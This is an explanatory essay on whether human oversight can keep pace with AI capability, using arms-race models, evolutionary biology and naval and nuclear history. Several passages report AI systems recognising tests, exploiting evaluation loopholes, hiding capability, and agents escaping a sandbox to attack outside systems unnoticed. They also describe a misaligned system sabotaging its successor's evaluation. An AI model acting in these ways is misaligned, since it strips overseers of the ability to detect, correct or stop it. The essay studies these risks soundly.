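# The race between human oversight and AI capability: can human institutions keep pace indefinitely?

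## What the race is and who is running it

Oversight of artificial intelligence means observing, judging and correcting what an AI system does. The human institutions that do this work include safety teams inside AI companies, outside evaluators, regulators, legislatures and courts. Developers release more capable systems every few months, and a test or rule that suited one generation may not suit the next. It seems that oversight must keep improving for as long as AI does, and nobody has shown that it can. This is why people describe an arms race between AI systems and those who try to restrain them.

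Whether human oversight must keep improving indefinitely depends partly on how the technology develops. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or flatten out, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. If AI capability levelled off, overseers would have to reach a fixed level once and stay there, which would be easier than keeping up with capability that never stopped growing.

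### The two sides

An overseer is whoever carries out oversight: a person, an institution, or an AI system that people have reason to trust. Because AI systems can be overseers, the race is not strictly between humans and machines. Institutions also differ in their response times, meaning the time from a change in AI capability to an effective institutional answer. A developer's safety team can examine a model before anyone outside the company uses it, while a court usually considers the same model only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

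Human overseers face frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build from them to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The capability gap is how far such a system's ability exceeds its overseer's. The gap varies by task. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

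A wide gap is dangerous only when the AI system is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, losing control requires a system to have both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

"Loss of control" has looser and stricter meanings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes one strict wording, under which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". But the paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and notes that a chatbot getting round a single guardrail is technically a case of it. *SysAdmin* excludes isolated misbehaviour in experiments and keeps the term for situations in which people cannot reliably adjust a system through oversight,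 intervention, correction or shutdown. The strict meaning, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, is the useful one for a question about the long run, because the question would already be settled if every evaded guardrail counted.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, could change the speed of everything else. A 2026 article in the National Law Review cites one developer's report that its model led 26 per cent of internal research and development tasks by August 2026. This suggests that people still lead most of this work, though a good deal less of it than the state of the art a few years earlier would have suggested.

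### Three races under one name

The phrase "AI arms race" usually refers to a rivalry between groups of people, either developers or states, with AI as their means of competing. Each fears that another will get there first. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes an early version of this worry in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about machine intelligence as a danger. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that major nations would have to choose between surrendering national decisions to machines and submitting to nations that had already done so.

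Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other physical machines, describes the institutional task as observing, interpreting and responding to a technology's effects. It argues that delay in this task comes before the other harms, because it determines whether anyone can detect and reduce them before they become entrenched. Unlike a race, the pacing problem does not require an opponent. A ministry that drafts rules for delivery robots faster will fall behind by less, and the robots will not change their behaviour because drafting has begun, although their manufacturer might change its own or lobby the ministry.

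In an adversarial race, each side adapts to defeat the other, so an improvement on one side can prompt a response from the other. AI systems can adapt to oversight in two ways. A model may detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Training may also produce behaviour that evades oversight without any intention by the model, because developers reward behaviour that passes their checks, including unwanted behaviour that a flawed check misses.

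The question of whether oversight can keep up involves both the pacing problem and the adversarial race. Rivalry between companies and states sets the speed, since a developer that fears falling behind has reason to cut testing short and hand more of its research to AI. One institution can face both problems at once. An evaluator whose tests go out of date because models have become better at chemistry has a pacing problem. If the tests go out of date because models recognise them, the evaluator has an opponent, or something that behaves like one, and writing new tests faster may not be enough.

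### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear of machine supremacy is older than the computer. In 1863, Samuel Butler wanted people to destroy every machine. The modern argument begins with Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage. This is thin as an argument about oversight because it goes straight from superior ability to control and leaves out what the people in charge would be doing in the meantime.

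In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that human overseers would react too late. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who named and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He granted that people may be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But if they understand it only after the machine has finished, their criticism is useless, much as a driver's reactions are useless once the car has hit the wall. This problem can arise without superhuman intelligence, because it depends only on the machine's speed. To avoid it, human understanding would have to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

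Wiener gave the example of machines that learned from their own games of checkers and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He still expected that, for a long time at least, the brain would outperform the machine at some level, "even though this level may shift upwards and upwards". In such a race, humans would keep their lead by continually moving to higher levels.

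In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good added the feedback loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo has noted that those who quote the line tend to leave out this condition.

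Good's condition is important because he assumed that human understanding would not keep up, as Wiener wanted it to, and hoped that the machine would tell people how to control it. He also favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

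### What "keeping pace" could mean

People who want oversight to keep pace with an AI system might mean that overseers should match its ability, verify its work, or retain the power to stop it. Wiener's checkers machine shows how these differ. Its programmer could no longer match its play after a day or so, but could still verify its work, since anyone who knows the rules can check that each move is legal and see who won. The programmer could also still turn the machine off.

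The race looks hopeless if keeping pace means matching AI's ability, but that is the kind of keeping pace that overseers need least. Auditors routinely check work they could not have produced. How far checking can substitute for ability depends on the work. A computer program that must pass a known set of tests is much easier to check than a business strategy whose faults will show in five years.

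The power to stop is less secure than it seems, even though it looks like the least demanding of the three. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the brain receives no information about the body's position. An operator with a working switch but no information about the system has the same problem. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and that a failure in any one of these breaks the loop. Control also requires what cyberneticians call requisite variety, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to intervene often enough.

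Good had his own doubts about the switch by 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. A machine could recommend that its own operators be appointed and paid well, and later replace them with robots. The switch would still be there, but people would be less willing to use it. So the power to stop a system depends on at least some power to verify, and a workable meaning of "keeping pace" probably requires both that overseers can check enough of what a system does to know when to intervene and that they still have the means to do it.

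Someone who asks whether "humanity" is keeping up can also miss differences between groups. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. For example, a developer may be able to halt a model that its national regulator can neither inspect nor stop.

The word "indefinitely" makes the standard much harder to meet. Overseers who manage frontier models for ten years and fail in the eleventh have kept pace by any ordinary measure, but not indefinitely. Some failures are also permanent. Institutions often improve by learning from lapses they notice and repair, but loss of control in the strict sense takes away the means of repair. Whether any balance between oversight and capability can last forever under that risk is a separate and contested question.

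### Is an AI system an opponent?

The best reason to call this an arms race is that AI systems already respond to oversight in ways that weaken it. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The National Law Review article describes a case in which agents from a group of about 1,200 in a developer's test environment broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing space), coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. No agent alerted a researcher, and the developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets, another AI company, began tracking the attack. By that account, the agents were only trying to pass a test, which suggests that a system can work against the limits placed on it without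 being hostile to people.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) extends this worry to successive generations of AI systems. If a developer delegates research to a misaligned system, that system could sabotage the evaluation of its successor. The developer could then put the successor to work with too few safeguards, and each round would start with a more capable misaligned system than the last. Nobody has observed a complete "misalignment cycle", but some of its parts exist, including the delegation of research to AI systems and evaluation awareness.

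Still, a system that can notice an overseer will not necessarily oppose it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which scores frontier systems on 29 evaluation tasks, found that most of them readily recognise monitoring but only some interfere with the monitor. If opposition came automatically with capability, more of the systems that recognise monitoring would probably interfere with it.

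That split leaves room for the main objection to the analogy, which is that a system that shares its overseers' aims is not an opponent, however capable it becomes. Developers also build AI systems and choose their training data, rewards and hardware, whereas an army does not build its rival. Wiener concluded in 1960 that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Chin and colleagues go further by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people could keep control of the things they care about without any direct control over AI systems. Working on the aims of AI systems might then be more valuable than building ever better monitors.

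The objection seems right about what would end the adversarial race, but much weaker on how anyone would know it had ended. Someone has to establish that each new generation of systems shares human aims, and a system that behaves well only because it recognises a test looks, during the test, exactly like one that always behaves well. Wiener had a different doubt. People want a machine to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought it could not be completely both. He compared such a machine to the clever Greek slave in a Roman household, who must often have ended up directing his master.

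Shared aims would not solve the pacing problem either. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He left something out of his instructions and found out too late, even though nothing in the factory resisted him.

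## How an arms race behaves

An arms race can escalate without limit or settle at a steady level. Which happens depends less on how hostile the two sides are than on how strongly each reacts to the other. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson showed this with a pair of equations. Biologists later developed a separate theory of arms races between species. Neither theory fits AI exactly, but both help to show what would have to be true for oversight to keep up.

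### Richardson's equations

Suppose that two rival countries hold arms at levels x and y. In Richardson's model, these levels change at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to its rival's arms. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the growth, because arms are expensive and a country that already has many is less willing to add more. The constant g is a standing grievance against the rival. A positive g makes the country arm even when neither side has any weapons, while a negative g means it is broadly content. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the second country. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, which generalises the equations, treats k and l as measures of mutual fear.

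Arms levels stay constant when both rates are zero, at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If ab is greater than kl, the brakes outweigh the fears and the two countries move towards this balance from any starting point. If ab is less than or equal to kl and both grievances are positive, they keep arming without limit.

If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, and both countries start with nothing, their arms are always equal and each equation reduces to dx/dt = 1 − x. Arms grow more and more slowly towards a level of 1, reaching about 63 per cent of it after one year and 95 per cent after three. If both countries are three times as reactive, so that k = l = 3, and nothing else changes, the equation becomes dx/dt = x + 1, and arms grow faster the more of them there are. Each side's level is about 1.7 after one year, 19 after three and 22,000 after ten. The equations still balance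 at x = y = −1, but neither country can reach that point by adding weapons.

The grievances affect where a race settles but not whether it settles. Doubling g and h in the first example moves the balance from 1 to 2 and leaves it stable. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes on Richardson's work, also considers two countries that are content but easily frightened, so that g and h are negative while k and l are large. With k = l = 3, a = b = 2 and g = h = −1, the balance at x = y = 1 becomes a tipping point. If both countries start slightly above it, they escalate, even though neither wants anything from the other. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggression was "really only defensiveness".

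To apply the equations to AI, x could stand for the strength of oversight and y for AI capability. The two sides of a race can be different kinds of thing. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of castle design and siege equipment. The second equation fits AI less well than the first. Overseers react to capability, so k is positive, but developers make models more capable mostly for reasons largely unrelated to oversight, so l is small and h is large. With recursive self-improvement, more capability would mean faster growth, so b would be negative and would no longer act as a brake. The race could then settle only if stronger oversight slowed development, which would make l negative too.

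### How well the equations fit real races

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, their combined spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Richardson plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, and the points lay very close to a straight line. The annual increase was about 73 per cent of the amount by which spending exceeded £195 million, as the model predicts for a runaway race. But he had only four points, and he had simplified the equations by assuming that the two alliances were equally fearful and equally restrained.

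Even a perfect fit would not show that the countries were reacting to each other. Smith points out that spending would also grow exponentially if arms industries and ministries pushed up budgets at home, or if both sides were responding to a third country. The coefficients are also ambiguous, since *a* could measure fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or how quickly a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. Later researchers have estimated the equations from longer runs of data, and most surveys of their work find only limited evidence of the kind of stable relationship Richardson proposed. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

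So the equations predict poorly. Richardson thought they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and governments sometimes do stop to think. The general result about reactions and brakes is still useful. But if AI capability and spending on oversight both grew quickly for a decade, that alone would not show that either had caused the other to grow.

### The Red Queen

The biological theory starts from a 1973 paper, "A New Evolutionary Law", in which the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that a species' chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed, according to UChicago Medicine's *Evolutionary theorist Leigh Van Valen, PhD, 1935-2010*. His explanation was that every species lives among others that are also evolving, so a predator, parasite or competitor soon matches each improvement. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character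 in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

If the same held for oversight, a long record of success would be no reason to expect more success. However, the law of constant extinction is contested. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues note in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that other researchers have questioned the strength of the fossil evidence. Johnson writes in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* (2025) that it is unclear whether young species generally die out faster than old ones, and that the Red Queen hypothesis would be compatible with either answer. The idea that rivals force each other to keep changing has much better support than the claim about extinction.

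Only some of these contests escalate. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish races in which each side must exceed the other, as with a snake's resistance and the strength of a newt's poison, from contests in which one side must match the other, as a parasite must match the genes of its host. In a matching contest, rare types do well because the enemy has adapted to the common ones, so the advantage keeps shifting between types without either side becoming stronger. One kind of contest can turn into the other. In a laboratory experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity at first escalated together. But resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness, and the escalation gave way to a constant turnover of strains. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the strains turned over in this way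 from the beginning.

AI oversight has versions of both kinds of contest. When overseers try to follow a model's reasoning, the contest is one of exceeding, because a more capable model is harder to follow. When a test fails because models have learned to recognise it, the contest is closer to one of matching, and an evaluator might do better to replace the test with an unfamiliar one than with a harder one.

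### Lives and dinners

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs asked what might give one side the advantage. Their best-known answer is the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Natural selection should therefore act more strongly on rabbits, which should keep them ahead.

In a passage that Smith quotes, the two distinguish a single chase between one fox and one rabbit from the much slower race between foxes and rabbits as lineages. They compare the chase to a submarine hunting a ship, and the race to submarine designers trying to learn from earlier failures. AI oversight also runs on these two timescales. A monitor that watches an agent carry out a task is in a chase that may last for minutes, while the people who design monitors are in a race that lasts for generations of models. Winning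 most of the chases today is weak evidence of who is gaining in the longer race.

The life-dinner principle seems to favour the overseers, because people have far more to lose from a failure of oversight than an AI system does. But *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) models the principle formally and finds that an opposing effect can easily outweigh it. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a typical rabbit rarely meets a fox, while every fox must keep catching rabbits. Dawkins named this the rare-enemy principle a few years after the 1979 paper.

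In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if the predators' sensitivity to starvation is below a certain limit. That limit is the square of a predator's successful attacks per unit of time, multiplied by the number of predators per prey animal and by the ratio of the predators' background death rate to the prey's. If a predator attacks once per unit of time and succeeds half the time, and the two species have equal numbers and background death rates, the limit is 0.25. With ten prey to each predator, it falls to 0.025, so the life-dinner principle holds in far fewer cases.

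AI training can reward behaviour that slips past a flawed check, and this may create a similar imbalance. A model can meet the same check a great many times during training, whereas a regulator may see a serious failure once in several years. The side with less at stake could then adapt faster because it has more encounters to learn from. This is only an analogy, because institutions learn by thinking about their failures as well as by surviving them. They can also get more practice by studying near misses or staging attacks on their own systems.

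Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its best possible form and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains by changing, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the race may go round in cycles. In a second model by McLean and colleagues, the faster animal wins each encounter. Predators and prey often ended up evolving at the same pace, so both kept getting faster while the difference in speed and the share of successful attacks stayed constant. The model left out the disadvantages of running faster, which might end the race in nature. Still, a permanent, constant gap is one possible result of an arms race, and the most relevant one for institutions that expect to trail the technology they oversee.

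### A chase with a delay

The pacing problem amounts to overseers chasing AI capability. A short calculation illustrates how far behind they would be. It is not a result from the literature, and the letters g and k have new meanings in it.

Suppose AI capability rises by a steady g points a year on some index, and the overseer's level on that index is the highest capability it can handle. The overseer learns of changes in capability d years late, so the gap it sees is the difference between capability d years ago and its own level today. It closes that gap at a rate of k per year.

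When the visible gap is small, the overseer improves more slowly than the AI and falls further behind. A larger visible gap then makes it improve faster, until it too is gaining g points a year. This requires a visible gap of g/k. Meanwhile capability has risen by a further gd points that the overseer has not yet seen. The true gap therefore settles at

gap = g/k + gd = g(1/k + d)

The part in brackets is the overseer's response time, which is d years to notice a change plus 1/k years to act on it. The gap is the pace of AI multiplied by this response time.

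If capability rises by 15 points a year and the overseer takes two years to respond, the overseer stays 30 points behind. If the pace doubles to 30 points a year, the gap doubles to 60 points unless the response time falls to one year. Suppose the overseer needs one of those two years to notice a change and the other to act on it. For the first year after the pace doubles, the overseer keeps improving at the old speed, so the gap has grown from 30 points to 45 by the time the first evidence arrives.

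Cutting only one part of the response time has a limited effect. With perfect and immediate measurement, this overseer would still take a year to act and would remain 15 points behind at the original pace. A legislature that could pass a law overnight but learned about each new model a year late would be just as far behind.

A pace that keeps rising is much harder to match, because the gap grows without limit unless the response time keeps falling. To hold the gap roughly constant if the pace doubled every two years, a response time of two years would have to shrink to about three weeks within a decade and about 17 hours within two decades. (These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for a steady pace.) Safety teams with automated tools might manage three weeks. It is hard to imagine a court or a legislature doing so, and some of their delay exists for good reasons.

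*When Governance Falls Behind* (Lingenfelter, 2026), an essay in a personal newsletter, describes the same problem as a race between how fast a governed system changes and how fast its governors can learn. Lingenfelter points out that the slow steps in government, such as hearings and rights of appeal, prevent arbitrary decisions and force officials to justify themselves. He also argues that governance is "structurally behind" whenever its cycle of observation and correction takes longer than the system takes to change materially. The formula suggests that this is true but not always serious. An overseer with any delay is behind any technology that is changing, and the seriousness depends on how much harm the technology can do while the overseer is that far behind.

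### A steady lag can still be fatal

Evolutionary biologists have studied an almost identical chase. As a climate warms, the ideal form of an animal's body or behaviour shifts, and the population evolves after it. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that the population falls behind at first, but selection grows stronger as the gap widens, until the population evolves as fast as the ideal shifts and the gap stays constant. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, a study that applies this theory to real animals, compares that lag with a critical lag at which the population can only just replace itself. Beyond the critical lag, the population shrinks and loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further.

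A constant gap can be mathematically stable and still be too wide to survive. In Kopp and Matuszewski's account, the damage from lagging behind a changing climate rises roughly with the square of the speed of change, so doubling the speed does about four times the harm. There is no reason to expect the same exponent for AI, but the harm from weak oversight could easily rise faster than the gap, because a slightly overmatched overseer misses small faults, while a badly overmatched one may miss a system that is working against it.

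*Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) warns that a population may change at a steady pace and appear to be tracking its environment while it falls further behind each generation. The paper reports simulations of 119,984 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Only 6,158 of them, about 5 per cent, kept up for the full 240,000 generations. That percentage depends on the speeds of change chosen for the simulations, so it is not a general survival rate. Even long survival did not show that a population could keep up indefinitely. Of the 6,762 populations that lasted at least 10,000 generations, about 600 later died out.

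With a two-year response time, an overseer can handle a capability two years after it first appears. That delay may be tolerable for writing convincing spam, but it could be far too long for designing a dangerous pathogen or disabling a monitor, and the exposure recurs with every new danger. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of safety without some knowledge of where the dangerous thresholds lie, which the formula does not include.

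### What the chase leaves out

The formula also generously assumes that a wider gap always produces a faster response. But in McLean and colleagues' model of running speeds, selection was strongest when predator and prey were evenly matched. It weakened for both once either was far ahead, because a small improvement no longer changed who won. An institution might similarly give up trying to understand systems that are far beyond it. It could also reach its maximum rate of improvement. If an overseer can never improve by more than 20 points a year, it can follow a pace of 15 indefinitely, but at a pace of 30 it loses at least 10 points every year, however wide the gap becomes.

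Deception alters the result more than delay does. If AI systems hide a fixed 10 points of capability from their overseers, the gap settles 10 points wider, but if they hide a fixed proportion, it never settles. For example, if they hide a tenth of their capability and capability grows by 15 points a year, the true gap eventually widens by 1.5 points a year indefinitely. The gap the overseer can see stays constant, so it would appear from its records to be keeping up. The overseer might detect the deception through evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as incidents in real use, but could not detect it from the formula alone.

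AI also has more than one developer and more than one overseer. Smith notes that in Richardson's model three countries can be unstable together even though each pair would be stable alone. If every country has a brake of 2 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 1.5, two countries reach a stable level because 1.5 is less than 2. With a third country, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 3, and the race escalates without limit. The pace of AI, which the chase formula takes as given, may depend in this way on how many companies are competing. Overseers may also have to divide the same staff among more systems, which would lengthen their response time just as the pace increases.

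Finally, the capability gap varies by task, and so does the speed of the race. An average would hide the gaps that matter. An overseer that was 10 points behind on average could still be 60 points behind in the skills needed to break into a computer network, and it would need a much shorter response time for those skills than for others.

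## What military arms races show

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War until Germany could no longer afford to keep up. The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons for four decades and later got rid of most of them. Code-makers and code-breakers took turns in the lead for centuries before modern encryption made encrypting a message take far less computation than breaking the encryption. These three races ended for different reasons, and some of those reasons would help AI overseers more than others.

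### Battleships

Germany began the naval race with building programmes in 1898 and 1900. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that their architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, aimed for only two large warships for every three British ones. He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and force Britain to treat it as an equal. A plan like this is weak because the other side can change the ratio by building more ships.

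Germany built 14 battleships between 1900 and 1905, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*. In 1906, the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed that it made all earlier battleships obsolete. Most of those were British, so the new design wiped out Britain's lead and gave Germany an opening, as Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. AI overseers could suffer a similar reset if developers changed how models work and years of accumulated tests lost most of their value.

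Both countries switched to the new type. The yearly figures in History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* add up to 19 dreadnoughts for Britain and 13 for Germany from 1906 to 1912. Germany briefly built faster, adding seven across 1908 and 1909 while Britain added four. A German law of 1908 raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four, and many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster. After the "Navy Scare" of 1909, the British government responded with a massive building programme of its own.

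The first dreadnought cost over £2 million, twice as much as a conventional battleship, according to Spartacus Educational's *Dreadnoughts and the First World War*. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, told the German ambassador that Britain would spend £100 million to keep Germany from gaining naval supremacy, enough for nearly fifty ships at that price. By comparison, the planned cost of Tirpitz's first programme was 58 million marks a year, or a little under £3 million, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

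Germany fell back mainly because it could not raise the money. Britain brought in new taxes, even though doing so caused a constitutional crisis, while Germany's political structure made new taxes much harder to pass. Critics in Germany also argued that the army should come first. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required. According to Bönker, clear-headed observers had seen almost from the start that Britain would win, but German naval leaders struggled to admit it.

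Britain and Germany never agreed to end their naval race. The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin for talks in February 1912, but neither side would accept a deal that left it worse off. Historians disagree about how much of Britain's warship building was a reaction to Germany. Until well after 1906, British planners were thinking more about France and Russia.

The side with more money won. That is not an encouraging precedent for overseers, who would need to outspend AI developers to win the same way.

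### The security dilemma

Germany said its fleet was for defence, but Britain still felt threatened. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem, in which the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British troops nearer to Berlin. He was right, but Germans also knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

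The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Suppose a country can cancel out $100 of its rival's spending on attack with $50 of defence. If the rival reacts in the same proportion, it adds $25, the next reaction is $12.50, and total spending approaches $200. If each reaction instead has to be 20 per cent larger than the last, spending never stops growing. Richardson's fears and brakes follow the same logic, but the offence-defence balance gives a reason why countries might react strongly or weakly. It also affects whether it is better to strike first or wait, and therefore the risk of sudden war.

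The other factor is whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds only fortresses, which cannot be used to invade a neighbour, gives some evidence of its intentions, while battleships give much less. Jervis combines the two factors into four possible worlds. The worst is where attack has the advantage and both kinds of weapon look alike, because even peaceful countries then have to arm like aggressors. The safest is where defence has the advantage and the weapons look different.

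AI oversight does badly on the second factor. An AI monitor that can understand a frontier model must itself be highly capable, and much of the research needed to build it could also go into the next frontier model. The first factor is harder to judge because it probably differs by task.

People can also badly misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders believed that attack was far stronger. They bought many arms, reacted sharply to each other's purchases and planned to strike quickly. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the available technology, nobody would have had a reason to strike first. An AI overseer might make the opposite mistake, believing that monitoring is easier than it is and relaxing when it should not.

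### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

Nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. The superpowers relied instead on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. Even a successful first strike therefore made no sense. In Jervis's terms, this had the same effect as an advantage for defence, because both sides could be secure at once.

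Missile defence threatened this arrangement. If a country needs 100 warheads to reach their targets and its rival builds a system that stops half of those launched, the country will want 200. The rival may then want more interceptors. The United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm a Soviet defence, and the new missiles were also better at destroying Soviet missiles on the ground. Each step was a plausible response to the one before, but together they gave both countries more weapons without making either safer.

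The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 addressed the cause of this cycle. It limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty limited defences because a country that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis notes that some supporters of arms control opposed defences around cities but favoured defences around missile fields, which protected the ability to retaliate. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

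The treaty did not stop the superpowers from building offensive weapons, and their arsenals kept growing into the 1980s. In NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team for the New START treaty, says each side had around 12,000 warheads aimed at the other at the Cold War peak. Common estimates put the two countries' total stockpiles, including weapons in storage, at more than 60,000 warheads in 1986.

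The fall began as relations improved. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that their talks in Reykjavik a year later broke down over an American missile defence plan, but that a 1987 treaty eliminated a whole category of missiles and a 1991 treaty required large cuts in long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, brought each side down to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, about an eighth of the peak. Under it, the two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* puts their combined stockpiles at about 8,000 in early 2026.

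New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the American or Russian nuclear arsenal. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the old limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty, and his secretary of state called a deal without China impossible. The Pentagon has estimated that China, which had around 200 warheads in 2019, will have more than 1,000 by 2035. China's buildup makes the problem worse than it was in 1972, because a third rival can upset a balance between two, as in Richardson's model.

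When New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. By August there was no dialogue at all, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and they set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

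So the nuclear race has not exactly ended. The rivals stopped racing for about forty years, and whether they will start again is unclear.

### How many weapons are enough

Deterrence did not require parity. In the 1960s, analysts at the US Defense Department estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry and kill 30 per cent of the population. Using 800 would raise the industrial damage to only 77 per cent, because there was little industry left to hit. It would kill many more people, but a government that was not deterred by 400 warheads would probably not be deterred by 800.

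This idea, called sufficiency, is that beyond some point more weapons add little to a country's security, whatever its rival has. Submarines made that point easier to reach. Jervis observes that one side's submarine-launched missiles are not much use for destroying the other's submarines, so each country could decide how many it needed without counting its rival's. Less than one per cent of American national income went on deterring a direct attack, and most of that paid for insurance against very unlikely disasters.

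Strategists raised two main objections. Some thought allies and neutral countries would take the size of an arsenal as a sign of power, so a country with fewer missiles would lose influence even if it was perfectly safe. Others thought a nuclear war might be limited, with each side destroying a few targets at a time, so the side with more weapons could outlast the other. Jervis replied that both objections depended heavily on what leaders believed. If the weaker side made clear that it saw no meaningful difference in strength, the stronger side could not safely count on it to back down.

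This reply works better as advice than as a prediction. Both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons long after they had enough, and leaders still find large arsenals hard to give up. In November 2026, Trump said of nuclear weapons that "you only need about ten", but added that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

### Do arms races lead to war?

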